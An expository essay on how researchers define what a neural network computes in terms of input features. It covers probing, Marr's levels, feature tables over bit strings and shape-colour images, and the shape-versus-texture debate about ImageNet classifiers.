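# Computation and the computational role of features in neural networks

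## Inputs, features and representations in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, adjustable steps of arithmetic. Researchers who study these networks often say that a network "computes" the colour of an object, or that two properties of a picture "play the same role" in it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) defined both phrases in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. In their definitions, a network's computation is its input-output behaviour, described in terms of the properties of the input that matter to the task. The role of such a property is what its value contributes to the output once the network has computed that value. These definitions rest on a few simpler terms, which can be introduced using a picture of a red circle on a plain background.

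### From picture to answer

The network receives the picture as numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with red, green and blue intensities for each pixel, is represented by 150,528 numbers. This raw data is the input, written I. The network then produces an output. If its task is to tell seven colours apart, the output is seven numbers, one per colour, and the colour with the largest number is the answer. Seen from outside, a network is a function from possible inputs to possible outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens within networks, starts from the same description and adds that the function depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

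A neural network has layers between its input and its output. A layer is a group of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. In the simplest design, a unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it and applies a nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights in these sums make up most of the network's parameters. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the whole process as a recursion in which the activity at layer 0 is the input, the activity at each later layer is a function of the activity at the layer before, and the activity at the last layer is the output. Without the nonlinear rule, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute some properties. The standard example is whether exactly one of two switches is on.

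A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them using labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct answer. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the label as a single number, and an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this number. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks this way on 3,430 pictures of coloured, textured shapes, going through the whole set 90 times.

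A network with enough parameters can memorise its training pictures, so researchers test it on held-out inputs that played no part in training. Hermann and Lampinen used a demanding version of this test. When the task was colour, they left some shapes out of the training pictures altogether, so a network might have to return "red" for a circle without ever having seen a circle. Lampinen and colleagues later used a milder test, with training and test inputs drawn from the same distribution, but required higher accuracy on it, above 95% for every feature and often 100%, apart from a few cases that they flag. Passing the milder test shows that the network has done more than memorise, but not how it would handle pictures of a kind absent from its training.

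### Features and their values

Lampinen and colleagues define a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property of the input and treat it as a function f that takes the input and returns a value. If I is an image of a red circle, then f_colour(I) = red and f_shape(I) = circle. "Colour" is the feature and "red" is the feature value. A network that has to report both properties has the pair [circle, red] as its target. Other kinds of input also have features, such as whether a sentence contains the words "to be or not to be", or whether exactly one of the first and third bits in a string is 1.

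A feature discards most of the information in the input. If the circle moves to a corner of the image, thousands of pixel values change, but f_colour(I) still returns red. The definition also doesn't refer to a network. The circle is red whether the network is trained, has random weights or doesn't exist, so a researcher can determine the feature value first and then study what a particular network does with it.

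The definition needs the word "task-relevant" because the number of reddish pixels in the top row is also a function of I, and nobody would list it among the things a colour classifier computes. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the features are mostly the ones they trained the network to output. Hermann and Lampinen use "feature" a little more loosely. They call shape, texture and colour all features of their pictures even when the network's task concerns only one of the three. This usage is convenient because it lets us say that shape is a feature that a network trained only on colour does not need for its task.

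### Representations

The representation of an input, written φ(I), is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the units in some part of the network. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments included a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, that they modified to have 29 units in each of two layers near the output. In either layer, φ(I) for the red circle is a list of 29 numbers. A second network, or the same one after another hour of training, would give a different list for the same picture.

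The network may represent red in the joint pattern of the numbers in the list, without any single number standing for red. Brains can represent information this way too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read off the variables of a task after excluding every neuron that was selective for one of those variables on its own.

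### Other things that "feature" can mean

In much of interpretability, the study of the insides of trained networks, "feature" refers to something on the φ(I) side of this distinction. Joshi and colleagues list four such uses of the word, and the table applies each to the red circle.

| Sense of "feature" | What the object is | For the red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A single unit | One unit that is active when the picture contains red |
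| Linear direction | A weighted combination of activations that varies with some property | The mix of the 29 activations that rises with redness |
| Dictionary element | One of the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns | A dictionary entry that becomes active on red pictures |
| Circuit component | A node in a subnetwork that causally explains a behaviour | A node through which colour information reaches the output |

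A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Joshi and colleagues note that all four uses pick out an internal part of the network on which a researcher can intervene. They attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and there is evidence behind that disagreement. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders do not give a unique breakdown of the activity. Hu and colleagues point to a finding that individual entries can change from one training run of the autoencoder to the next while the broader subspaces they occupy stay the same. They advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

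From here on, "feature" means a property of the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, also starts from a feature of the input and then examines in what sense the model represents it. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activity that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it. Under their definition, a network cannot carry a feature without using it. If a feature is a property of the input, such as the colour of a picture, whether the network uses it remains an open question. However, naming a feature in this sense does not show where in the network to look for it.

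### Decoding a feature from activity

The usual way to look is decoding, also called probing. The researcher freezes the trained network so that its weights can no longer change, runs a set of pictures through it and records φ(I) for each. A second, much simpler classifier then learns to predict a feature value from the recorded activity. Hermann and Lampinen used a single linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

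predicted value = softmax(W φ(I) + b)

Here W and b are the decoder's own weights, fitted separately from the frozen network. If the decoder returns "circle" for new pictures of circles far more often than chance, shape is decodable from that layer. The decoder's labels can differ from those used to train the network, so a researcher can look for shape in a network trained only to identify colour.

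Hermann and Lampinen first decoded from untrained networks with random weights and found all three features well above chance, with colour perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet (the last of the layers that scan the image in small patches). Although such a network cannot name a colour, it preserves colour information in a form that a linear classifier can pick up. Training then made the feature the task required more decodable, unless it was already at the maximum, and made the others less decodable, though still above chance, which was one in seven in these experiments.

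A decoder's own capacity can also make its results misleading. A decoder with many layers may compute the feature from partial information in the activity, and even a simple one may memorise its training examples. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple decoders and a control task, in which the same decoder is trained on randomly assigned labels. Only the difference between its accuracy on the real labels and its lower accuracy on the random ones counts as evidence about the representation. Low accuracy on the real labels doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complex for that decoder to extract.

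### Marr's three levels

Decoding concerns the inside of a network, while Lampinen and colleagues define computation by the network's behaviour. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated such matters into three levels, all of which he thought necessary for a complete understanding of an information-processing device. He explained them using a supermarket cash register. The top level is the problem the device solves, meaning what it does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation partly because the order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the bill. The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing the numbers down and an algorithm for working on them, such as Arabic numerals with the rule of adding the last digits first and carrying. The lowest level is the physical realisation, in wires and transistors or in a child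 with a pencil, who may well follow the same algorithm. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so one problem can be solved by many procedures and one procedure can be physically realised in many ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to artificial networks, with individual units and circuits at the lowest level. A definition of computation by input-output behaviour is closest to the top level, though whether behaviour alone is enough to define computation remains in dispute.

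### Where activity and output come apart

A network does not always use the information that can be decoded from its activity, and the information that matters most to its output does not always take up most of that activity.

Shape can be decoded above chance from the network trained only on colour, although shape had no connection with the labels. It is therefore doubtful that the network uses shape, but researchers have to intervene to find out, because decoding cannot settle the question. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such interventions on vision transformers that count objects. A transformer keeps a separate vector of activity, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the final layer, a decoder could read the count with high accuracy from the tokens that covered the objects, yet replacing the activity of those tokens did not affect the network's predictions.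 In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens changed the predictions, even though decoders recovered little about the count from them.

Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case in BERT, a language model from 2018. A linear decoder recovered a word's part of speech with more than 97% accuracy, but removing the information such decoders use hardly affected how well the model predicted words. This suggests that BERT barely relied on that information for prediction, though Barez and colleagues caution that the behaviour may survive a removal because the network holds the same information elsewhere too.

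The other mismatch appears even when the network clearly uses both features. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to report, through separate outputs, the value of one particular bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. By the end of training, it made no errors on either output in the held-out test. The two features had the same role, since each determined one output. The researchers then plotted the activity of the last layer before the output along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed two clusters, and the single bit alone determined which cluster a point belonged to. Whether the sum was odd had almost no visible effect on the plot, so someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network just copies one bit.

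## Describing what a network computes in terms of features

Lampinen and colleagues define a computation as input-output behaviour "described at the abstract level of the task-relevant features". For example, a vision network might learn to report the shape and colour of the object in a picture. If it also gets them right on held-out pictures, they say it computes the features shape and colour. By the same standard, their network for strings of bits computes both the value of one bit and the parity of four others (whether their sum is odd).

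This definition treats a computation as behaviour, so only the inputs and outputs count. The networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained on colour alone compute colour but not shape, because they never output a shape, even though a decoder can recover shape from their activity. The description is also abstract, so it refers to values such as "red" and "circle" rather than pixel intensities. Finally, the features must be relevant to the task, so someone has to know what the task is, which was easy in these experiments because the researchers had built the tasks themselves.

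"Compute" also has broader uses. The introduction of the same paper counts how a system implements its behaviour as part of its computations, though the formal definition leaves implementation out. Wolpert (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, defines the computation of a physical system through maps between the system's evolution over time and that of an abstract machine, so his definition includes the steps leading to the answer. Two networks that always gave the same answers could therefore perform different computations under Wolpert's definition, but not under that of Lampinen and colleagues.

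### The description as a table

Lampinen and colleagues state their definition in words, but it goes into symbols easily. Let h(I) be the answer that a network h gives for the input I. The network computes the features f₁ to fₖ over a set of inputs D, according to a rule G, if

h(I) = G(f₁(I), …, fₖ(I)) for every I in D.

The rule G takes feature values and returns an answer, so the input affects that answer only through its features. A claim about what the network computes must include G as well as the features. If any G were allowed, a network that answered "red circle" to every picture would count as computing every feature, because G could ignore the feature values and always return "red circle".

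In most of the 2024 experiments, each feature has its own output and G returns the feature values unchanged, so G(circle, red) = [circle, red]. A network that must output "yes" for red circles and "no" for everything else needs a G that combines the two values. In both cases, if the features have finitely many values, G can be written as a table that lists the output for each combination of values.

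On the left-hand side, h(I) has to be the label someone reads from the network's output, because the raw output is a list of numbers. Two networks might give "red" scores of 3.1 and 7.4, and their answers would still agree if red had the highest score in both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the general point that saying a system computes a function presupposes that its inputs and outputs stand for something, as a row of 1s on the tape of a Turing machine (an idealised computer) stands for a number. For a classifier, the training labels determine what each output unit stands for. The table leaves out any other information in the numbers, including how far "red" scored above the other labels.

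The equation implies that any two inputs in D that agree on all k features get the same answer, however much they differ in other ways. A researcher can test this without knowing G. If the network gives different answers for even one such pair, no table based on those features describes it exactly.

### One hundred rows for shape and colour

The pictures in the 2024 vision experiments show objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, which makes 1,000 combinations. Suppose a network outputs only the shape and colour. Its table has 10 × 10 = 100 rows, and the row for circle and red has the answer [circle, red]. The table doesn't include texture or position, so the network's answer must not change with either.

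This is a strong demand because a single row covers many pictures. The older picture set of Hermann and Lampinen has the same numbers of shapes, colours and textures. *SynCo* (2026), a paper on learning from paired inputs, reuses that set's design and gives its dimensions. The shape occupies a 128-by-128-pixel square that can lie anywhere inside a 224-by-224-pixel canvas, which leaves 97 possible positions across and 97 down, or 9,409 in all. With ten textures, the row for red circles covers 94,090 pictures, before counting the random rotations of shape and texture, and the answer has to be [circle, red] for every one of them.

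The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on single-object pictures also output texture, so the full table for one of them has 1,000 rows. The 100-row table is still correct for the same network if we ignore the texture output. In the full table, changing the texture must change the texture output and leave the other two outputs unchanged.

### Four rows for four billion strings

The network trained on strings of 32 bits is a cleaner case, because we can count every possible input. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Call the single bit A and the four parity bits W, X, Y and Z. The features are

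f₁(I) = A and f₂(I) = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2, so that f₂ is 1 when the sum is odd. Two features with two values each give four rows.

| A | W + X + Y + Z | Answer | Inputs in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | [0, 0] | 2³⁰ |
| 0 | odd | [0, 1] | 2³⁰ |
| 1 | even | [1, 0] | 2³⁰ |
| 1 | odd | [1, 1] | 2³⁰ |

Each row contains the same number of strings, even though one feature depends on one bit and the other on four. A row fixes the value of A and the parity of the four parity bits. Half of the 16 possible settings of those four bits have an even sum and half have an odd one, so each row allows eight. The remaining 27 bits are noise and can take any values. Each row therefore contains 1 × 8 × 2²⁷ = 2³⁰ strings, a little over a billion. Training takes far longer to get the parity answers right than the single bit, but the table doesn't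 show this difference.

A longer table would fit the same network. We could treat A, W, X, Y and Z as five separate features, which gives 32 rows of 2²⁷ strings each, and have G compute the parity. We could also treat all 32 bits as features, but the table would then have one row per string and would just list everything the network does. We can move computation between the features and the rule like this, and the equation still holds. The four-row table is the most informative of the three because it groups the most strings per row, a billion that the network treats alike. The equation doesn't determine which features to use. If two features always varied together in D, it couldn't even separate them, which is one reason Lampinen and colleagues made their features statistically independent.

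### The inputs that a description covers

A description can be true over one set of inputs and false over another, so the claim has to include D. Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on 4,096 strings, about one in a million of the possible ones. If D were the training set, a network that had merely memorised those strings would satisfy the equation perfectly, but it would do no better than chance at computing the parity of other strings. In the 2024 paper, D is in effect the distribution from which the researchers drew both training and test inputs.

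Even a small detail of that distribution can matter. The strings are 32 bits long in the paper's main text but 64 in its appendix, which also states that the single bit appears in four positions at once in the main experiments. If the appendix is right, the four copies always agree, so D contains only one in eight of all 64-bit strings. The table still has four rows, and it would be correct whether a network read just one of the copies or used the sum of all four. To tell such networks apart, a researcher would have to feed them strings from outside D.

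In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. They prove that if no training input has a component in a certain direction, the weights that handle that direction can take any values without affecting the training error. Two networks can therefore agree on every training input but disagree on inputs that have a component in that direction.

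In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan imagines a visual mechanism on Earth whose internal states correlate with the edges of objects. An exact physical duplicate operates on a planet where light behaves differently, and there the same states correlate with shadows. Both devices compute the same mathematical function of their raw inputs. Egan takes that function to be the proper description of what such a device computes, since it holds in any environment. She treats talk of edges or shadows as a gloss that helps explain what the device is good for in a particular environment.

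On Egan's view, the primary description of a colour classifier would be the function from 150,528 pixel intensities to seven scores, and "computes colour" would be secondary. Lampinen and colleagues use "computes" only for the description in terms of colour. I don't think the two views disagree about any fact about the network.

In practice, a claim about colour holds only for the kinds of picture it was checked on, while the function from pixels to scores is the same for any picture.

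### Different networks, one computation

The table leaves out the weights, the internal code and the procedure, so networks with the same table can differ in all three. Egan gives an example from outside machine learning. According to one theory, the brain guides a reaching hand by subtracting the hand's position vector from the target's. A mariner who knows the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure can set a course to the treasure by the same subtraction.

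The weights are the easiest of the three to vary. The network for bit strings has four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. If we swap two units within a layer and move their connections with them, every output stays the same. The units in these layers have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible orders, and as long as no two units are identical, each order gives a different setting of the weights. We can also rescale the weights without changing the outputs. These units pass positive sums on unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and any bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

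Reordering and rescaling barely change the internal code, but Braun and colleagues show that the code can change almost beyond recognition while the output stays the same. Their linear network has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. For an input x, the hidden activity is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. In a network that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, they used this kind of freedom to choose weights that made the hidden activity form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. A linear network cannot compute parity, so the algebra does not transfer directly to the network for bit strings, but Braun and colleagues report simulations in which the same principles persist in nonlinear networks.

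*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 paper, discusses a more extreme case: homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting it gives what the same step would have produced from the plain numbers. A system that worked this way could have the same feature table as an ordinary network, although nobody without the key could read its internal states. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper offers it as a conceptual case.

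Procedures can differ even when the internal code is perfectly readable. For example, suppose two procedures test whether exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. The first checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks for "X without Y" and "Y without X", and answers yes if it finds either. Their answers always agree, but their intermediate results do not. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give different intermediate results in the first procedure and identical ones in the second.

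Ordinary training produces such variety. Lampinen and colleagues trained ten networks on the bit strings from different random starting weights, and trained others on parity before adding the single bit. The networks that reach perfect accuracy on both features count as computing the same thing, but they may still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. For instance, Braun and colleagues found that only some of the solutions with identical outputs still perform well when noise is added to the weights.

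### Evidence from held-out inputs

Checking every input is rarely practical, so the evidence for a description comes from a sample. Lampinen and colleagues use the held-out test, with its threshold of 95% for each feature. A perfect score is strong evidence, but how strong depends on the size of the test. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 512 held-out strings, as many as Hermann and Lampinen used in their experiments with bits. We can then be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow about 25 million errors over all 2³² strings.

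The choice of rows to test also matters. The training set for the single-object pictures held 8,192 images, about eight for each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, colour and texture. If the combinations were drawn at random, fewer than one would be expected to be missing. The held-out test therefore checks new pictures in rows that training had already covered. *SynCo* assigns 800 combinations to training and reserves the other 200 for evaluation, so it tests whether a network can fill in rows that were absent from training. A network that had learned each combination separately could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Whether such a network "computes shape and colour" depends on whether D includes the unfamiliar combinations.

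Training a network to output a feature does not guarantee that it computes the feature. In a supplementary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at a time, drawn from a set of five that ranged from easy to hard. With a small training set, the networks generalised the hardest feature reliably only when the other features were all linear, such as the value of a single bit. In the other cases, the networks' behaviour on new inputs could not be described in terms of the hardest feature, even though they were trained to output it.

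### Descriptions that are nearly right

When accuracy is below 100%, the equation holds for only most inputs in D, and the description must state what fraction. That fraction can be lower than the accuracy on each single feature. If a network gets shape right 95% of the time and colour right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Joint accuracy would be 95% if the errors always fell on the same pictures and 90% if they never did, so independence is close to the worst case here. The gap between single-feature and joint accuracy widens with more features. With eight features and independent errors, the network gets all eight right only 66% of the time if each is 95% accurate, and 92% of the time if each is 99% accurate.

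These percentages don't show where the errors are. Suppose a network matches the 100-row table except that it calls every red triangle a circle. Red triangles are 1% of the pictures, so the network can still be 99% accurate on shape, well above the threshold, even though one row of the table is wrong every time. Correcting that row would make the table an exact description of the network. If the network instead failed on triangles with one particular texture, no 100-row table would be exact, because the network's answer would depend on a feature that the table omits. If the errors followed no pattern in shape, colour or texture, adding texture to the table would not help either. A researcher can distinguish these cases by sorting the errors by row, and then by the properties that the table omits.

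How much a 95% threshold rules out depends on the feature. The four parity bits have 16 settings, each making up 6.25% of the strings. A network that got just one setting wrong every time would score 93.75% on parity and fail.

Calling any of these answers an error assumes that the network should compute G. Egan notes that describing a device by a function usually involves idealisation. Addition is defined for infinitely many numbers, and no physical adder can handle them all. A device can also malfunction and return the wrong sum. She distinguishes malfunction from cases where a device does its usual mathematical work but in unsuitable circumstances, as when a visual system mistakes a shadow for an edge in poor light. The network that misnames red triangles is more like the visual system than the broken adder. Its arithmetic works as usual, and we could equally say that it computes a slightly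 different function without any errors. Lampinen and colleagues can speak of errors because they constructed the datasets and therefore know which computation is correct.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to output five properties of strings of balanced brackets, including the type of the first bracket and the greatest depth of nesting. The networks did not reach perfect accuracy in every case, and they learned some properties better than others. An accurate description of such a network needs a separate accuracy figure for each property, because an average would overstate how reliably the network computes the harder ones.

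## Finding out which features the description should name

A feature table's usefulness depends on which features it lists, and correct answers on a limited set of inputs may not show which ones it should list. Suppose a network is trained only on pictures of red circles, labelled 1, and blue squares, labelled 0. It then answers correctly on new pictures of red circles and blue squares. Because shape and colour always vary together in these pictures, its answers could depend on shape, colour or some combination of the two.

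### Four rules that fit the same pictures

Two shapes and two colours make four kinds of picture. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Training settles the answers for red circles and blue squares, which leaves 2² = 4 rules. These differ only on red squares and blue circles, which were absent from training.

| Rule for answering 1 | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
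|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red and circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher needs both red squares and blue circles to tell the four rules apart. If the network answers 1 on blue circles, "circle" and "red or circle" both still fit, and only red squares can distinguish them. The researcher also needs several pictures of each kind, because a network might answer 1 on some red squares and 0 on others. Its answer would then depend on something else, such as the size of the square, and none of the four rules would describe it.

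If D contains only red circles and blue squares, all four descriptions are true of the network. The choice between them matters once someone uses one to predict the network's answers on other pictures.

When features have more values, far more rules fit the training data. In some of their experiments, Hermann and Lampinen paired each of seven shapes with its own colour. A table of every combination of shape and colour has 49 rows, and the training pictures cover only 7 of them. Each of the other 42 rows could hold any of seven answers, so 7⁴², or about 3 × 10³⁵, tables fit the training pictures perfectly. Nearly all of these are arbitrary lists of answers, but they include "report the shape" and "report the colour", which a held-out test with the same pairing of shapes and colours cannot distinguish.

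### Conflict tests

A conflict test uses inputs for which the candidate features predict different answers. In the small example, these are the red squares and blue circles. Researchers often reduce the results to one score, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either feature.

The score is easy to compare across networks, but it loses information that the rows contain, because quite different computations can get the same middling score. The rule "circle" scores 100% for shape and the rule "red" scores 0%. "Red and circle" gives 0 on both kinds of conflict picture, which is the right answer by shape for the red square and by colour for the blue circle, so it scores 50%. "Red or circle" gives 1 on both and also scores 50%, as would a network that answered at random.

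### Correlated features in the 2020 experiments

Hermann and Lampinen studied what networks learn from such correlated features. They generated 100 versions of every combination of shape, texture and colour, so they could choose how often two features matched in the training pictures. If triangles were matched with red, for example, a matching probability of 0.5 made half of the triangles red, and a probability of 1 made all of them red.

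When two features matched perfectly, either was enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers decoded each feature from the network's activity, using pictures in which the features varied independently, because a decoder trained on red circles and blue squares could get "shape" right by picking up colour. Colour was much more decodable than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was more decodable than texture when the label depended on that pair. The ranking was the same in AlexNet, in ResNet-50, a deeper image network, and in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the weaker feature less decodable than before, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

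These results concern what the networks represented. They make it likely that the answers depended mostly on colour in one case and on shape in the other, but only tests on pictures where colour and shape conflict could confirm that.

An experiment with 32-bit strings used networks' outputs to measure how much they relied on each of two features. The hard feature, whether exactly one of two bits was 1, matched the label in 90% of cases. The easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, matched it at a rate that the researchers varied from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one feature, they used test strings in which the other no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, despite the hard feature's 90% rate. We therefore can't identify the features a network uses by finding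 the best predictors in its training data.

### Decodable does not mean computed

In the same experiment, a decoder could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy even when the feature built from that part of the string was unrelated to the label. As with shape in the networks trained only on colour, being able to decode information was not evidence that the network computed the feature. Decoding shape from a network's activity therefore cannot show which of the four rules the network follows.

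Correlated features can also mislead researchers about what a decoder has found. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a decoder that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. The decoder may rely mainly on information about which word it is, since particular words tend to belong to particular categories. The red-circle example involved the same problem, but with the network instead of the decoder.

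In the counting networks of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, decoding and effect also differed for the one token that collects information about the whole picture. By the middle layers, a decoder could recover the count from this token with about 90% accuracy, but replacing the token's activity changed the answer only when the replacement was made in the final layers.

### Texture or shape in ImageNet networks

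Photographs have correlated features too, since an elephant's outline usually comes with an elephant's skin. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could in principle succeed by using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues reported a conflict test on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), in which they used style transfer to combine the shape of an object from one category with the texture of another.

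The test set had 1,280 hybrid images in 16 categories, which combined shapes from 160 source images with textures from 48. The networks mostly classified the hybrids by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. The human data came from 97 observers and about 49,000 trials. Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on restyled images in which texture no longer reliably indicated the label, and the same architecture then learned to use shape. The original preference for texture therefore came at least partly from correlations in the training photographs.

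*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether the hybrids isolated texture. The transferred textures also included colour and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so there was more texture than shape to detect. The human observers chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

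Their own method, suppression, was to weaken one feature in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network kept. The four rules show how this differs from a conflict test. Suppose a network treats grey objects as not red and objects with scrambled outlines as not circles, and we test it on equal numbers of red circles and blue squares.

| Rule | Conflict score for shape | Accuracy without colour | Accuracy without shape |
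|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| red | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| red and circle | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| red or circle | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Suppression distinguishes "and" from "or", which the conflict score does not. But suppressing one feature at a time can miss features that the network uses. If a network computes "red or circle", its answer for a red circle stays the same when either feature is suppressed, because the other is enough to produce it. A researcher has to suppress both features together to see that the answer depends on them.

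Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

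| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters when the 6-by-6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With better training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy after that shuffle, and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, came closest to the human figures. When they suppressed two features at a time, networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. The smaller loss without texture therefore can't be explained by shape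 making up for an equally useful texture signal.

Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, so a description of what CNNs use has to include the kind of images they were trained on. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet.

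Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raised a more serious difficulty. A drop in accuracy depends on how much the network relies on a feature and also on how much useful information the operation destroys. Shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. They therefore estimated the damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. For each condition they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and defined

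damage = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean).

A value of zero means the categories are as easy to separate as before. The next test compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests they relied more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the 2025 conclusion, but Jiang and colleagues used different operations as well as matching their strength. Much of the difference lies in how severely each team disrupted shape. The 6-by-6 shuffle left the basic ResNet-50 with 28% of its accuracy, while a representative warp in the 2026 experiments left a ResNet-50 with 72%. Blur also disrupts shape, so it doesn't test texture alone. Under a representative blur, one of the paper's two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion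 to the operations, networks, pictures and measurements they used.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found two problems with how the original test is scored. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also considers only a small set of categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed every label, CNNs named the shape's category on 4% of the hybrids and the texture's on 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither, so the score left out most of the answers.

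Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in 20 categories. The images present shape and texture separately, in forms that people can recognise. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label among all labels. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the 2018 hybrids and 0.49 on the new images, where 0.5 means no preference. The new test measures how well a network recognises each feature alone, so it doesn't show which feature would determine the network's answer when the two conflict.

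The 2018 result remains good evidence about how networks classify those hybrids, but it only weakly supports the broader claim that ImageNet networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture. The later experiments do not establish the opposite either, because their results depend on how the researchers weaken each feature and how they match the amount of damage across features.

### When a simplified model stands in for the network

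A researcher can simplify the network's internal activity and study the resulting model instead of writing a feature table. Agreement between this model and the network on familiar inputs is as inconclusive as it is for a feature table. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to predict closing brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to choose the type that matched the most recent unclosed bracket.

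The trained networks were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which compares vectors computed at each position to select which earlier bracket to use. They kept only the directions along which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

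With just four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues' analysis suggests that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new arrangements.

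Another simplification had the opposite problem. It made the layer use information from only the highest-scoring earlier bracket instead of combining information from several. This model agreed closely with the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so anyone who used it to predict the original's behaviour there would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

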